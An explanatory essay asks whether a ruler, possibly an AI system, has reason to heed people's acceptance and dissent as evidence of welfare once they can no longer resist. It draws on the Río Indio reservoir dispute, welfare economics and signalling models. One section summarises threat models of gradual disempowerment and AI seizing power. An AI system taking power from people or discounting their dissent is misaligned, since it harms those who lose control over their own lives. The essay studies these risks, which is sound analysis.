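# Popular acceptance as evidence of welfare when people can no longer resist

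## Why a ruler might care whether people accept a decision

Popular acceptance is the agreement people express with a decision that affects them, and dissent is the disagreement they express. The ruler who makes the decision may be a government, an elite, a company or an AI system. Rulers have usually cared about acceptance and dissent because people have leverage: they can obstruct a decision by withholding labour, taxes, votes or obedience, or they can revolt. But acceptance and dissent may also show whether a decision is doing people good, and a ruler who wanted people to fare well could use that information even if nobody had the power to resist. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of the work that gives people leverage today, so it has become a practical question whether a ruler with nothing to fear would still have good reason to ask if people accept a decision.

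### The Río Indio reservoir

A dispute in Panama shows that acceptance can matter to a ruler for many different reasons. The Panama Canal uses more than 50 million gallons of fresh water per ship, drawn from lakes that also supply drinking water to over two million people. After a drought in 2023, the Autoridad del Canal de Panamá, the state agency that runs the canal, had to cut daily crossings from 36 ships to 24, according to its technical briefing *Agua del Futuro* (2025). The agency now plans to dam the Río Indio, a river to the west, and send the water to the canal through a nine-kilometre tunnel. Its board approved the project in early 2025.

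The new lake would cover 4,600 hectares and displace people in 38 farming communities. The agency's preliminary count in 2025 was about 2,500 people, but more recent reports put the number at about 2,000. The agency has set aside roughly $400 million for compensation, new homes and farmland (The Tico Times, *Panama to Begin Resettlements for Indio River Reservoir Next Year*, 2026), and plans to start the main construction in 2028.

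It is hard to tell how many residents accept the plan. For *The Panama Canal needs more water*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Arrieta, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) met a group of villagers in Limón de Chagres. None were in favour, but a villager who opposed the dam had gathered the group. The Star's *Panama's canal dilemma* (2024) described residents as deeply divided. A survey by the Coordinadora Campesina por la Vida, a farmers' organisation that campaigns against the dam, put opposition at 85 percent, according to Newsroom Panama's *Panama Canal* (2025). The canal authority points out that nearly 70 percent of residents have attended sessions about relocation and compensation, but people can attend without agreeing to move.

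### Permission, compliance, evidence and contentment

If the residents did accept, their acceptance could, first, give the authority moral permission. Taking a family's land and home ordinarily wrongs the family, and the family's free agreement can remove the wrong. The World Bank's *ESS5* (2018), guidance for governments that borrow from the Bank, sets a strict test for whether agreement is free. It classes resettlement as involuntary when people have no right to refuse. A sale is voluntary only if the owner can refuse without facing compulsory purchase. If the owner knows that the state will expropriate the land if talks fail, any deal they reach is a negotiated settlement, and the Bank still applies its rules on involuntary resettlement.

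The canal authority, the Autoridad del Canal de Panamá, works under this standard. Its *Marco de Compensación para el Proceso de Reasentamiento Involuntario* (2026) is a compensation framework for involuntary resettlement. Families can choose whether to move together or separately, which of two house designs they want, and where nearby their replacement land will be, but they cannot choose to stay. By the Bank's test, a family that signs has agreed to the terms of its move but has not given permission for the move itself.

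This helps explain why the two sides describe the consultation so differently. The authority has held more than 200 collective and individual meetings about how families would move, but the Coordinadora wants a consultation on whether to build the reservoir at all. In November 2026, about a thousand residents met Catholic bishops and complained that they had no adequate forum to be heard, according to Prensa Latina's *Farmers reject new artificial reservoir for Panama Canal* (2026). The World Commission on Dams, an international body that reviewed large dams, made "Gaining Public Acceptance" one of its strategic priorities. Dore and Lebel, in *Gaining public acceptance* (2010), interpret that priority as largely a matter of procedural justice, such as who gets included and who has access.

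Acceptance also secures compliance, because people who reject a move can sue, march or stay in their houses. The World Bank recommends negotiated settlements partly because they avoid the delays of formal expropriation. At a protest in Panama City in August 2026, the residents' spokesperson, Maricel Sánchez, said that they would not leave willingly, according to News Central's *Panamanians Protest Canal Reservoir Plans* (2026). The Coordinadora has gone to the Supreme Court. In Mongabay's *In Rio Indio, farmers fight Panama Canal reservoir project and displacement* (2026), Osvaldo Jordán, a biologist who studies Panama's dams, points out that mass protests in 2023 led to a national ban on open-pit mining. Delay would hurt the authority, which insists that the project cannot wait any longer, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Fenómeno del super Niño marca la entrega del estudio ambiental*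 (2026). Its environmental study, however, is not due until January 2027.

A ruler can also learn about people's welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them, from whether they accept a decision or object to it. Officials told Arrieta and colleagues that they expected the villagers to end up "better off", and a former head of the authority said that some of the communities had no electricity or drinking water. Alejandrina Muñoz, who lives in Limón de Chagres, replied that she had both. Another villager, Claudino Dominguez, asked what he would eat in a new house if he had no land to farm. Without needing a veto or a threat, Muñoz corrected a belief about living conditions, at least for her own household, and Dominguez pointed out a loss that a comparison of houses would miss.

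The reasons people give can be more informative than a yes or a no. Sánchez opposes the reservoir, but she also told Mongabay that her village has no proper road or health centre, and that she gave birth to her second daughter in a car on the way to a clinic two hours away. An official who recorded only her opposition would not learn that the village lacks a health centre, while one who recorded only that lack might wrongly conclude that she wanted to move.

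Lastly, being content may itself be part of a person's welfare. "We are happy here," Muñoz said. If her family moved to a larger house and resented it every day, the resentment would make their lives worse, whatever the house was worth. The contribution comes from the state of mind, so a resident who feels miserable but smiles for an official gains nothing from the smile.

These four roles usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur alone:

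- **Permission alone.** A family agrees to move because two million people need the water. The authority would have respected a refusal, though it could easily have overridden one. The family has given permission, but it made a sacrifice, so its agreement is no sign that the move is good for it. It is unhappy to go, and the authority did not need its cooperation.
- **Compliance alone.** A family signs because it expects the police to come otherwise. It would have signed however badly the move was going to affect it. The authority avoids an eviction and gets nothing else.
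- **Evidence alone.** A woman tells a census-taker in confidence that the new site would suit her children, because it is near a school. She then refuses to sign, angrily, because she thinks that the authority has no right to the valley.
- **Contentment alone.** The authority evicts a family by force. Years later the family has come to like its new village, and never tells anyone. Its life goes better for that, but nobody has obtained permission, cooperation or information.

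### How AI could end the need for compliance

Only the need for compliance depends on people's leverage, and the people of the Río Indio have little. Most are subsistence farmers, so the treasury can hardly rely on their taxes, whereas the canal paid it about $2.5 billion in 2024. The villagers can still go to court, vote, and try to win over other Panamanians whose work the country needs. The mining protests succeeded because many people joined them.

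Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole populations could lose this kind of influence. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. People steer institutions partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. On their account, institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A state needs workers to tax, staff to carry out its policies, and soldiers and police who will obey. A government that mistreats its population too badly risks losing them.

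AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens without seizing power. Companies and governments replace people because AI does the work better or more cheaply, and competitors displace those that hold back. As the state comes to rely on taxes on AI profits, it has little incentive to make sure citizens are represented. Citizens might use their votes to stop the process early, but companies that profit from it can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. AI may also give states more influence over what people think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that citizens' loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

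Each step describes an incentive, which does not determine what governments will do. The fiscal step, in particular, is not automatic. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main calibration, automation raises value added by 12 percent but shifts income towards lightly taxed capital. If foreign investors own the added capital, much of the new income can also escape taxation. Governments would then have to raise more revenue as a share of the economy, spend a smaller share on public services or charge people for using them. The model assumes full employment, so job losses would probably make the shortfall worse. A state in this position has lost part of the revenue its citizens used to provide, and it becomes independent of them only if it learns to tax AI.

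*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the argument that governments have less incentive to serve citizens whose support they do not need. It compares them to states that live on oil revenue, and urges governments to tax AI before they stop needing their citizens' support. An AI tax would itself give the state an income that does not depend on workers, so citizens would need to secure their claim on the money while they could still enforce it.

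*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a broader objection, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed many human workers, people would keep some leverage. The argument is best read as a conditional claim that if AI can replace people in nearly all the work states depend on, states lose one of their main reasons for seeking compliance through acceptance.

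Losing leverage would not by itself make people's lives go badly. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but his distinctions are useful for slower changes too. He distinguishes domination, in which someone holds illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Disenfranchised people could still have good homes, friends and interesting things to do, provided whoever held power wished them well. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is always bad.

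### The informational argument

A decision-maker with no need of compliance might still think that it ought to have people's permission. But it might not believe that people have a right to refuse, and then an appeal to permission would not move it. If it cares about welfare it will want people to be content, though it could pursue that by giving them what it thinks they like, without asking. The evidence that acceptance and dissent provide offers a more direct reason to ask, because it appeals to something the decision-maker already wants. This is the informational argument, and it has five premises:

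1. Acceptance and dissent vary with welfare.
2. People express them truthfully, although nothing backs what they say.
3. The decision-maker has not produced them itself.
4. They tell the decision-maker something that it does not know and cannot learn more cheaply.
5. The decision-maker wants people to fare well and acts on what it learns.

If all five hold, the decision-maker has reason to seek people's acceptance and pay attention to their dissent, even if they have no leverage. This does not mean the decision-maker must do what they say. The villagers' dissent is evidence about their welfare, which the authority would still have to weigh against the needs of everyone who drinks from the canal's lakes.

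Premises 1 and 2 are about the people. Dominguez's objection is evidence about his welfare only if he would have objected less to a move that was better for him, such as one to good farmland. He also has to say what he thinks. A family might exaggerate its attachment to the valley to get more compensation, or keep quiet about its doubts to stay on good terms with the officials who allocate houses.

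Premises 3, 4 and 5 concern what the decision-maker has done to people's opinions, what it already knows, and what it wants. The canal authority used its census both to listen to families and to inform them about the project, so a family's later agreement could partly reflect how officials presented the plan. Some of what families might say is already in the World Bank's guidance, which describes how displacement can impoverish people, scatter relatives and weaken communities. But an official could not learn from it how a particular family uses its kitchen.

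The authority revised its house designs after families commented on their shape, materials and layout. It has since refused to alter the agreed designs further, because changes would delay construction and the families' move. An agency that cared about the families and had a deadline might do this, but so might one that only wanted them to leave without a fight. Both kinds have a reason to consult the families as long as the families can still sue and protest, so the consultation alone is not enough to tell which kind this is.

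## When acceptance is evidence that people are better off

Premise 1 of the informational argument is that people are more likely to accept a decision that is good for them, and more likely to dissent from one that is bad for them. An old reason for believing this is that people live with the effects of a policy every day, so they notice harms that their rulers miss.

### Knowing where the shoe pinches

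The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), called each person "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". He thought this was true even when rulers meant well. In his view, Britain's governing classes sincerely wanted to help working people, who had almost no part in government, and willingly made sacrifices for them, but hardly any member of Parliament ever looked at a question as a working man would. For example, nearly all the leading members assumed that employers were in the right about strikes, although anyone who had studied the subject knew that it was not so simple. Mill thought that workers' views were sometimes as close to the truth as employers' views, though not usually closer, and that Parliament ignored them.

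Mill concluded that people need power of their own, because taking away their ability to protect their own interests is unsafe however good a ruler's intentions are. The only part of this used in the informational argument is the claim that even a benevolent ruler overlooks things that the people affected would notice.

The American philosopher John Dewey made the same claim in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), where he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Dewey was defending democratic participation against sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*. In the same way, a commuter can tell that a new bus timetable makes her late for work without knowing how to write a better one. Her objection is good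 evidence that the timetable hurts her, but weaker evidence about what should replace it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2022) explains in *Epistemología de la Democracia*, a translation of a 2006 paper, that Dewey also thought of policies as experiments. Officials try a policy, and the results include complaints, petitions and protests, which can show that it is not working. By then, people may know much more than they did when they supported the policy. When the United States added prescription drugs to Medicare, its public health insurance for older people, most people thought older patients went without medicines because they lacked money. Few foresaw that the many private plans, each with its own rules, would confuse patients.

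Anderson's main example comes from research by the economist Bina Agarwal on community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Villages set up these groups to manage shared forests that overuse had badly damaged, some of which yielded little more than twigs and monsoon grass. Five to seven years later, villages had flourishing forests, more biodiversity and higher incomes.

About half of the groups that Agarwal surveyed had banned gathering in the village forest. Much of the hardship fell on women, who gather most of the firewood and fodder. In many villages, the time women spent collecting firewood rose from one or two hours a day to four or five, and they took their daughters out of school to help. Women also turned to dung and dry leaves, which need constant tending and fill the house with smoke, and some gave up heating in winter. Agarwal points out in *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour*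 that groups that seem successful can conceal exclusion, inequity and inefficiency.

The groups heard little about this, because women made up less than a tenth of their members on average. Many allowed only one member per household, usually the man. Meetings clashed with cooking and feeding the animals, and when a woman did speak, the men might ignore her or walk out. The women said that the forests could sustain far more gathering, and outside experts agreed. They also said that women would make better guards, because they knew where people went to take wood. Some groups eventually added women to their patrols, and the patrols became more effective.

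Premise 1 concerns only what the women could report about their own lives. A woman who describes a five-hour search for firewood is giving evidence about how her life is going. The women also knew about things other than welfare, such as how much wood the forest could yield, but that is evidence about forestry, which an expert could also supply.

The men's acceptance may have been good evidence that the men were better off, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about the whole village. A decision-maker that hears from only some of the people affected can correctly judge how a policy affects each of them and still be wrong about its overall effect.

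The women's leverage also contributed to the reforms. Some groups changed after women defied the guards and broke the rules. Women also complained to governments and charities, which put pressure on the groups. They had been right about the forests before any of this, but the men had not listened.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

People who know how a policy hurts them may still accept things that are bad for them and reject things that are good. A theory of when to trust their judgement comes from a debate about welfare economics, which assesses whether policies make people better off. Economists often measure a policy's benefit by how much people would pay for it, which seems to assume that people are better off whenever they get what they prefer.

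Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject that assumption. People can prefer what is worse for them because they have false beliefs, and they can care about things other than their own interests. On this evidential account, preferences may still indicate welfare under certain conditions, but they don't constitute it, much as a high thermometer reading indicates a fever without being one. Hausman (2011), a book on how economists use the idea of preference, also criticises attempts to define welfare in terms of preferences.

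Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions that a person's choice must meet to count as evidence:

1. She has true beliefs about which options are open to her.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. She is trying to promote her own welfare.

Hersch illustrates the three conditions with a woman who has a drink laced with arsenic in front of her. If she meets all three, she will leave it alone. She might drink it because she does not know what arsenic is, or because she is in a fragile state and wrongly thinks she would be better off dead. She might also drink it knowing that it will kill her, because only her death will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people contains arsenic. In that last case she has made no mistake, but her choice is still not evidence that arsenic is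 good for her.

The conditions can fail in the same ways at the Río Indio. A family might refuse an offer because it wrongly believes it can stay, or accept because it underestimates how much it will miss its neighbours. It might also accept for the sake of people in the cities who need water.

A ruler can use the evidential account without knowing what makes a life good, which is one of its attractions. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure and someone who thinks it also includes knowledge and friendship can both treat a well-informed person's choice as a sign that she will be better off. Thoma (2020) describes another reason to rely on people's preferences. Many welfare economists defer to a person's own view of her interests because they do not want to impose anyone else's. They therefore have reason to keep deferring to her even if they could judge her welfare better than she can. The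 evidential account gives no such reason, so a ruler who relies on that account should stop deferring to people once the ruler has better evidence.

It is not obvious how to check the three conditions without a theory of welfare, since calling a person a competent judge of what is good for her requires some idea of what is good for her. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough. Nearly everyone agrees, whatever their theory, that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse.

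But platitudes settle only the obvious cases, where nobody needs to ask people what they want. Hersch therefore suggests a charitable reading. If people choose sensibly in these cases, policy-makers can infer that they also choose sensibly in similar cases that platitudes do not settle, such as whether to make school uniforms of cotton or polyester, or whether to require everyone to have health insurance.

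### When preferences conflict with other evidence

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that this defence of welfare economics is incomplete. Self-interested preferences could be some evidence of welfare but too weak to act on, so Hausman and McPherson still have to show that these preferences are reliable enough to use, or that they are in some sense the best evidence of welfare we have.

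Hersch objects that the evidential account supports other measures just as well. Platitudes suggest that people can usually judge how well their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction are evidence too. These surveys have weaknesses. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole, although nobody thinks a dime improves a life that much. But choices have weaknesses too. Governments can also look at life expectancy, literacy or crime.

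When measures of welfare favour different policies, the evidential account offers no way to choose between them, because it was meant to avoid taking sides about what welfare is. Hersch gives the example of a study of colonoscopies, which are painful examinations of the bowel. How patients felt about the procedure afterwards was almost uncorrelated with how long it had lasted (0.03), but was much more strongly correlated with the average of the pain at its worst and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). A patient may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain, provided that it ends gently. If welfare depends on total pain, that patient prefers the worse option.

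Economic growth raises a similar problem on a larger scale. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people within a country tend to report being happier, but the link is much weaker between countries and over time. Other economists dispute this. If Easterlin is right, a government that judges welfare by reported happiness rather than by income may see little reason to pursue growth.

Hersch considers the reply that such conflicts are rare, trivial or slight. He answers that whether to pursue growth is not a trivial question, and that the colonoscopy result could apply to any policy that causes pain or discomfort.

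These objections are less serious for the informational argument than for welfare economics. An economist who ranks policies by preferences alone needs preferences to be better evidence than the alternatives, but a ruler deciding whether to consult people needs only to expect their answers to add to what it already knows. Conflict between the measures can be useful. In the forestry villages, the forests recovered and incomes rose while women complained, and their complaints revealed a harm that the other measures had missed.

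This reply works when the measures conflict because somebody is missing a fact. But in the colonoscopy case, everyone can know how long each procedure lasted and how much it hurt, and still disagree about whether total pain or remembered pain matters more to the patient's welfare. A ruler facing such a conflict has to take a view about welfare, and people without leverage cannot stop it from choosing whichever measure favours its plans.

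### Votes and protests

The three conditions fit shoppers better than voters. A shopper gets what she chooses, so she has a reason to find out about it, and she is often buying for herself. A single vote among millions hardly ever changes the result, so a voter who has been careless about the facts is rarely worse off for it.

Voters may not be thinking of themselves, and Anderson argues that they should not simply vote for what they would like. In her view, market prices carry information about private preferences, while citizens discuss and vote to decide which problems are of public interest and what to do about them. For example, most people in a country might wish that everyone shared their religion, but that does not make other religions a public problem.

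If people follow Anderson's advice, their votes become less informative about their own welfare. A farmer at the Río Indio might vote for the reservoir for the sake of the cities, even if it would leave her worse off.

Votes about the public good might still be excellent evidence of what is good for the public. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem supporting this in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is right. Each votes independently for the option they believe is right, and each is more likely than not to be correct. Then the majority becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

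Anderson doubts the theorem tells us much about democracy. Citizens read the same newspapers and argue with each other before they vote, so their votes may not be independent. The theorem also holds even if all the voters are alike, whereas she thinks democracies learn from people's different experiences. And if majorities were almost always right, they would not need to listen to complaints afterwards.

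Votes are also harder to use as evidence of welfare when people's experiences differ. The theorem applies to questions with one right answer, but "Does the firewood ban make my life better?" had different answers for different villagers. If everyone had voted on that question, the result would have shown only whether the ban had more winners than losers, not how much the losers had lost.

Protesters, too, may object to something other than a loss of welfare. The women in the forestry villages objected both to the rules and to having had no say in them. They thought the rules unfair partly for that reason, and were more likely to break them. A woman could have joined their protest even if the ban had left her own household better off.

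An objection to an unfair procedure can still be indirect evidence of harm. If Mill is right that rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who take no part in a decision, an official who learns that a group had no say should check whether the decision has hurt the group.

An official can also ask separately whether the move would be good for a family, whether it would be good for the country, and whether the authority has treated the family fairly. Only the first answer is direct evidence of the family's welfare. Anderson makes a related point about elections, where discussion helps clarify what message voters mean to send.

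### Decisions that change what people want

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they assume are fixed. But some policies change those preferences, and Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) point out that this also changes the standard by which economists judge a policy's success. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* applies this point to climate policy. It reports that economists have developed several precise methods for assessing welfare when preferences change, but that these methods lead to different conclusions.

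Suppose a farmer at the Río Indio objects to the move because she loves working her land. The authority moves her anyway. Ten years later she runs a shop in the new village, enjoys it, and says she would hate to go back. She may have met all three of Hausman's conditions (knowing her options, judging well what suited her, and thinking of herself) both when she opposed the move and when she later favoured it.

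Her later approval may not show that the move made her better off, even though by then she has tried both lives. The move helped to produce that approval, and if she had stayed, she might have been just as glad to be a farmer. She might also approve only because she has learned to expect less.

The evidential account helps somewhat here. It holds that welfare does not consist in getting what one prefers, so if a farmer's preferences change when she becomes a shopkeeper, her welfare has not automatically changed too. An official can look for other signs, such as whether she is healthier and whether she still sees her friends. These signs are useful because she cared about health and friendship both as a farmer and as a shopkeeper.

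Acceptance is weaker evidence when a change is large enough to alter what people value. If AI did nearly all the work in a society, people who had grown up without jobs might value skill, status and leisure quite differently from their grandparents. Their acceptance of this life would then be poor evidence that the change had been an improvement, and their grandparents' acceptance would be an equally poor guide to how well it suited them. A ruler could learn more by making the change gradually, so that many people who remembered the old way of life could compare it with the new one.

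### How much acceptance and dissent reveal

Acceptance can be weak evidence of welfare. Suppose a measure is equally likely to help or harm a person. Of the people it helps, 80 percent accept it, but so do 40 percent of those it harms, perhaps because they have not yet noticed the harm.

Suppose a measure helps 100 people and harms 100 others. Of those it helps, 80 accept it and 20 object. Of those it harms, 40 accept it and 60 object. A person who accepts the measure therefore has a 67 percent chance of being helped by it (80 in 120), and a person who objects has a 75 percent chance of being harmed by it (60 in 80).

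Dissent is stronger evidence than acceptance in this example. A person has an 80 percent chance of accepting the measure if it helps her and a 40 percent chance if it harms her, a ratio of two to one. Her chance of objecting is 60 percent if it harms her and 20 percent if it helps her, a ratio of three to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds by these ratios. If the odds start even, acceptance makes them two to one that the measure helps her, and dissent makes them three to one that it harms her.

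To see when this reverses, let *a* be the share of helped people who accept and *h* the share of harmed people who accept, with *a* larger than *h*. Acceptance multiplies the odds of benefit by *a*/*h*, and dissent multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*). Dissent is stronger when

(1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*) > *a*/*h*.

Multiplying out gives *h* − *h*² > *a* − *a*², or *a*² − *h*² > *a* − *h*. Dividing both sides by *a* − *h* leaves

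*a* + *h* > 1.

When help and harm are equally likely, the rarer response is therefore the stronger signal. This is dissent if more than half of the people accept, and acceptance if fewer than half do.

The table gives the results for several imaginary populations, always starting from an even chance of help or harm.

| Population | Helped people who accept | Harmed people who accept | Chance of benefit if a person accepts | Chance of harm if a person objects |
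|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 40% | 67% | 75% |
| People distrust the government and object readily | 60% | 20% | 75% | 67% |
| People defer to the government and rarely object | 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |
| Some harmed people accept for the sake of others | 80% | 70% | 53% | 60% |
| Some helped people object because the process was unfair | 50% | 40% | 56% | 55% |

Nearly everyone in the deferential population accepts, so a ruler learns almost nothing from acceptance but should take the occasional objection very seriously. Concern for others and for fairness makes both acceptance and objection weaker evidence, because it brings the two acceptance rates closer together. If the rates were equal, neither response would be evidence of whether people are better off, and premise 1 would be false.

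A ruler also has to consider how often its measures do harm. Suppose that 90 percent of them help the people they affect, and that people respond as in the original example. An objection then raises the chance of harm from 10 percent to only 25 percent. The person who objects is probably still better off, but a 25 percent chance of harm may be too high if the harm is losing a livelihood.

Several objections are stronger evidence of harm than one, provided that people reach them separately. Suppose that a measure will either help two neighbours or harm them both, with equal probability, and that an objection from either one alone would raise the chance of harm to 75 percent. A second objection raises it to 90 percent if the other neighbour judged for herself, but leaves it at 75 percent if she simply repeated the first.

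All these results depend on the acceptance rates, which a ruler cannot work out from people's responses alone. To find that 40 percent of harmed people accept a measure, the ruler needs another way to tell which people the measure has harmed. The canal authority, for example, could record what each family says before it moves, then check several years later whether the family eats well, earns a living and still sees its relatives.

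## Whether complaints can be believed when nothing backs them

Premise 2 of the informational argument is that people express acceptance and dissent truthfully, even though nothing backs what they say. But people who want a decision changed may exaggerate how much it hurts them, and people who fear the decision-maker may pretend to be content.

### Exaggerated complaints

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it commits nobody to anything. A villager's warning that a dam would ruin her is cheap talk if she loses nothing by giving it and the official can ignore it. People who want the same thing can inform each other well through cheap talk because neither has a reason to lie, but it is less reliable when their interests differ.

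Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey when nothing backs the speaker's claims. Suppose a village in a drought needs somewhere between 0 and 100 tanker loads of water, with every number equally likely, and only the village knows the number. An official wants to send exactly what the village needs, because other places are short of water too. The village wants exactly 10 loads more than it needs, as a reserve, because it has nowhere to store any more than that.

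If the official believed whatever figure the village gave, a village that needed 40 loads would ask for 50. Once the official learned to subtract 10, the village would add 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But the village can still be believed if it is vague. Suppose it could need anywhere from 0 to 100 loads and says only whether it needs more or less than 30. The official then sends the middle of the range, which is 15 loads for "less" and 65 for "more". A village that needs 20 loads would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "less". A village that needs 40 would like 50, which is closer to 65, so it says "more". Both answers are honest.

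Crawford and Sobel proved that cheap talk takes this form under fairly general assumptions. The speaker in effect reports only which range the truth lies in, and can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. The village could credibly distinguish three levels of need if it wanted only 5 extra loads, but if it wanted 25 or more, the official could learn nothing from what it said.

### Feigned acceptance

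Fear distorts what people say in the opposite direction. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding what one really wants under social or political pressure "preference falsification." In *Now out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who despised their governments had kept quiet, which made the governments look invincible even to them. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that only weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin was telling an audience that he would never see one.

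Suppose ten people all dislike a policy, but differ in how many others must object before they will. The first objects whatever the others do, the second once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up objecting. If the second person were slightly more timid and waited for two others, nobody would join the first. The ruler would hear one complaint instead of ten, although all ten would dislike the policy as much as before.

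A ruler who does not need people's compliance has less reason to punish dissent, so people might speak more freely. But they might depend on that ruler for housing and income, and be afraid to annoy it. Letting them answer anonymously would remove that fear, but it would also let them exaggerate without consequences.

### When a protest costs something

Suppose a project would give other people a gain of 3 but harm one group. The harm would be either 1 (80 percent likely) or 10 (20 percent likely), and only the group knows which. The ruler is impartial and wants to maximize the total of everyone's gains and losses.

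If the group loses nothing by complaining, it complains whether the harm is small or large, because it would rather not be harmed at all. The ruler learns nothing from the complaint and has to rely on the expected harm, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The ruler goes ahead for an expected net gain of 0.2, and one time in five badly harms a group that had told it the truth.

Now suppose that protesting costs the group 2, perhaps in lost wages. A group that expects a harm of 1 will not pay 2 to prevent it, but a group that expects a harm of 10 will. Only the badly harmed protest, and the ruler stops the project when they do. The expected net gain is

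0.8 × (3 − 1) − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

The group has no leverage in this example, because its protest does not hurt the ruler. The ruler believes the protesters because of what they give up. Real strikes usually hurt both the strikers and their targets, so it is hard to tell whether a government gave in because it was afraid or because it was convinced.

Any cost between 1 and 10 would separate the two cases, but a high cost is wasteful. If protesting costs *c*, the expected net gain is 1.6 − 0.2*c*. When *c* is above 7, people would do better on average if the ruler ignored protests and everyone stayed at home. Above 10, even a badly harmed group keeps quiet, so a government that punishes protesters severely enough will hear no complaints from such a group, as in Kuran's account.

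Protesting also has to be similarly hard on everyone. Losing a day's wages may be trivial for one family and mean hunger for another. If protesting would do 12 units of harm to a poor group, that group will put up with a harm of 10, while a richer group might protest about a harm of 1.

### Why a huge petition can be uninformative

Combining the complaints of many people who each know a little may not correct for exaggeration. In Condorcet's theorem, large numbers make up for individual mistakes, but the theorem assumes that people vote for what they believe, and they may not do so if the ruler can ignore the result.

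Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, analysed votes in which shareholders advise managers, who can reject the advice. They found that these votes generally fail to convey shareholders' views when shareholders' and managers' interests differ, whereas binding votes always convey some information about those views.

A game in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) shows how this can happen with a petition. A computer secretly picks one of two jars with equal probability. The gold jar holds 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and the silver jar holds the reverse. Five citizens each see one ball drawn from the chosen jar. Each can then send a message telling a policy maker not to choose silver. The policy maker sees only how many messages arrive, and guesses which jar the computer picked.

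Everyone loses $2 if the policy maker guesses wrong. In the high-conflict version of the game, correctly choosing gold earns citizens $18 and the policy maker $1, while correctly choosing silver earns citizens $1 and the policy maker $8. The policy maker therefore wants to choose gold only if the odds that it is correct are at least 10 to 3. Citizens want gold even if those odds are only 3 to 20.

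Each gold ball multiplies the odds on the gold jar by 1.5, and each silver ball divides them by 1.5. A policy maker who could see all five balls would choose gold only if at least four were gold. Suppose citizens protest only when they see gold, and the policy maker waits for four messages. A citizen who has seen a silver ball knows her message matters only if exactly three others have sent one. In that case there are three gold balls and two silver ones, and the odds on gold are 1.5. At those odds she wants gold, so she protests despite her silver ball. Every other citizen can reason the same way. If they all protest whatever they see, the policy maker should ignore them.

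To put this generally, let *R* be the odds the policy maker needs, *C* the odds the citizens need, and *L* the factor by which one ball changes the odds. When there are just enough protesters to change the decision, the odds must be at least *R*. Replacing one of the gold balls with a citizen's silver ball divides them by *L*². She is willing to stay quiet only if the result is no higher than *C*, so honest protest requires

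*R*/*C* ≤ *L*².

In the high-conflict game, *R*/*C* is about 22, while *L*² is only 2.25. Citizens could protest honestly only if each one's ball pointed to the correct jar about 82 percent of the time, instead of the actual 60 percent.

Battaglini (2017) proved in *Public Protests and Policy Making* that protests cannot combine people's information if each person's is too imprecise, however many take part and even when their conflict with the policy maker is small. If the information is precise enough for the degree of conflict, a large protest can reveal almost everything the protesters know. Battaglini also found that people may be able to overcome imprecise information by sharing what they know first, for instance on social media. A group that has seen many silver balls may no longer want gold, even if a citizen who has seen only one still would.

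### What people did in the experiment

Battaglini and colleagues had more than 160 people play the game in a laboratory at New York University and more than 600 play online. Most sessions had five citizens, and some online sessions had fifty. They also ran a low-conflict version, in which the two sides' payoffs were similar enough for honest protest to be in everyone's interest. They called the players "first movers" and "second movers" so that opinions about real protests wouldn't affect how people played.

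In the low-conflict game, citizens sent the message 75 to 92 percent of the time after seeing a gold ball and 12 to 15 percent of the time after seeing a silver one. In the high-conflict game, the rates were 82 to 89 percent after gold and 35 to 40 percent after silver. Citizens were therefore five to eight times as likely to send the message after gold as after silver when conflict was low, but only a little over twice as likely when it was high.

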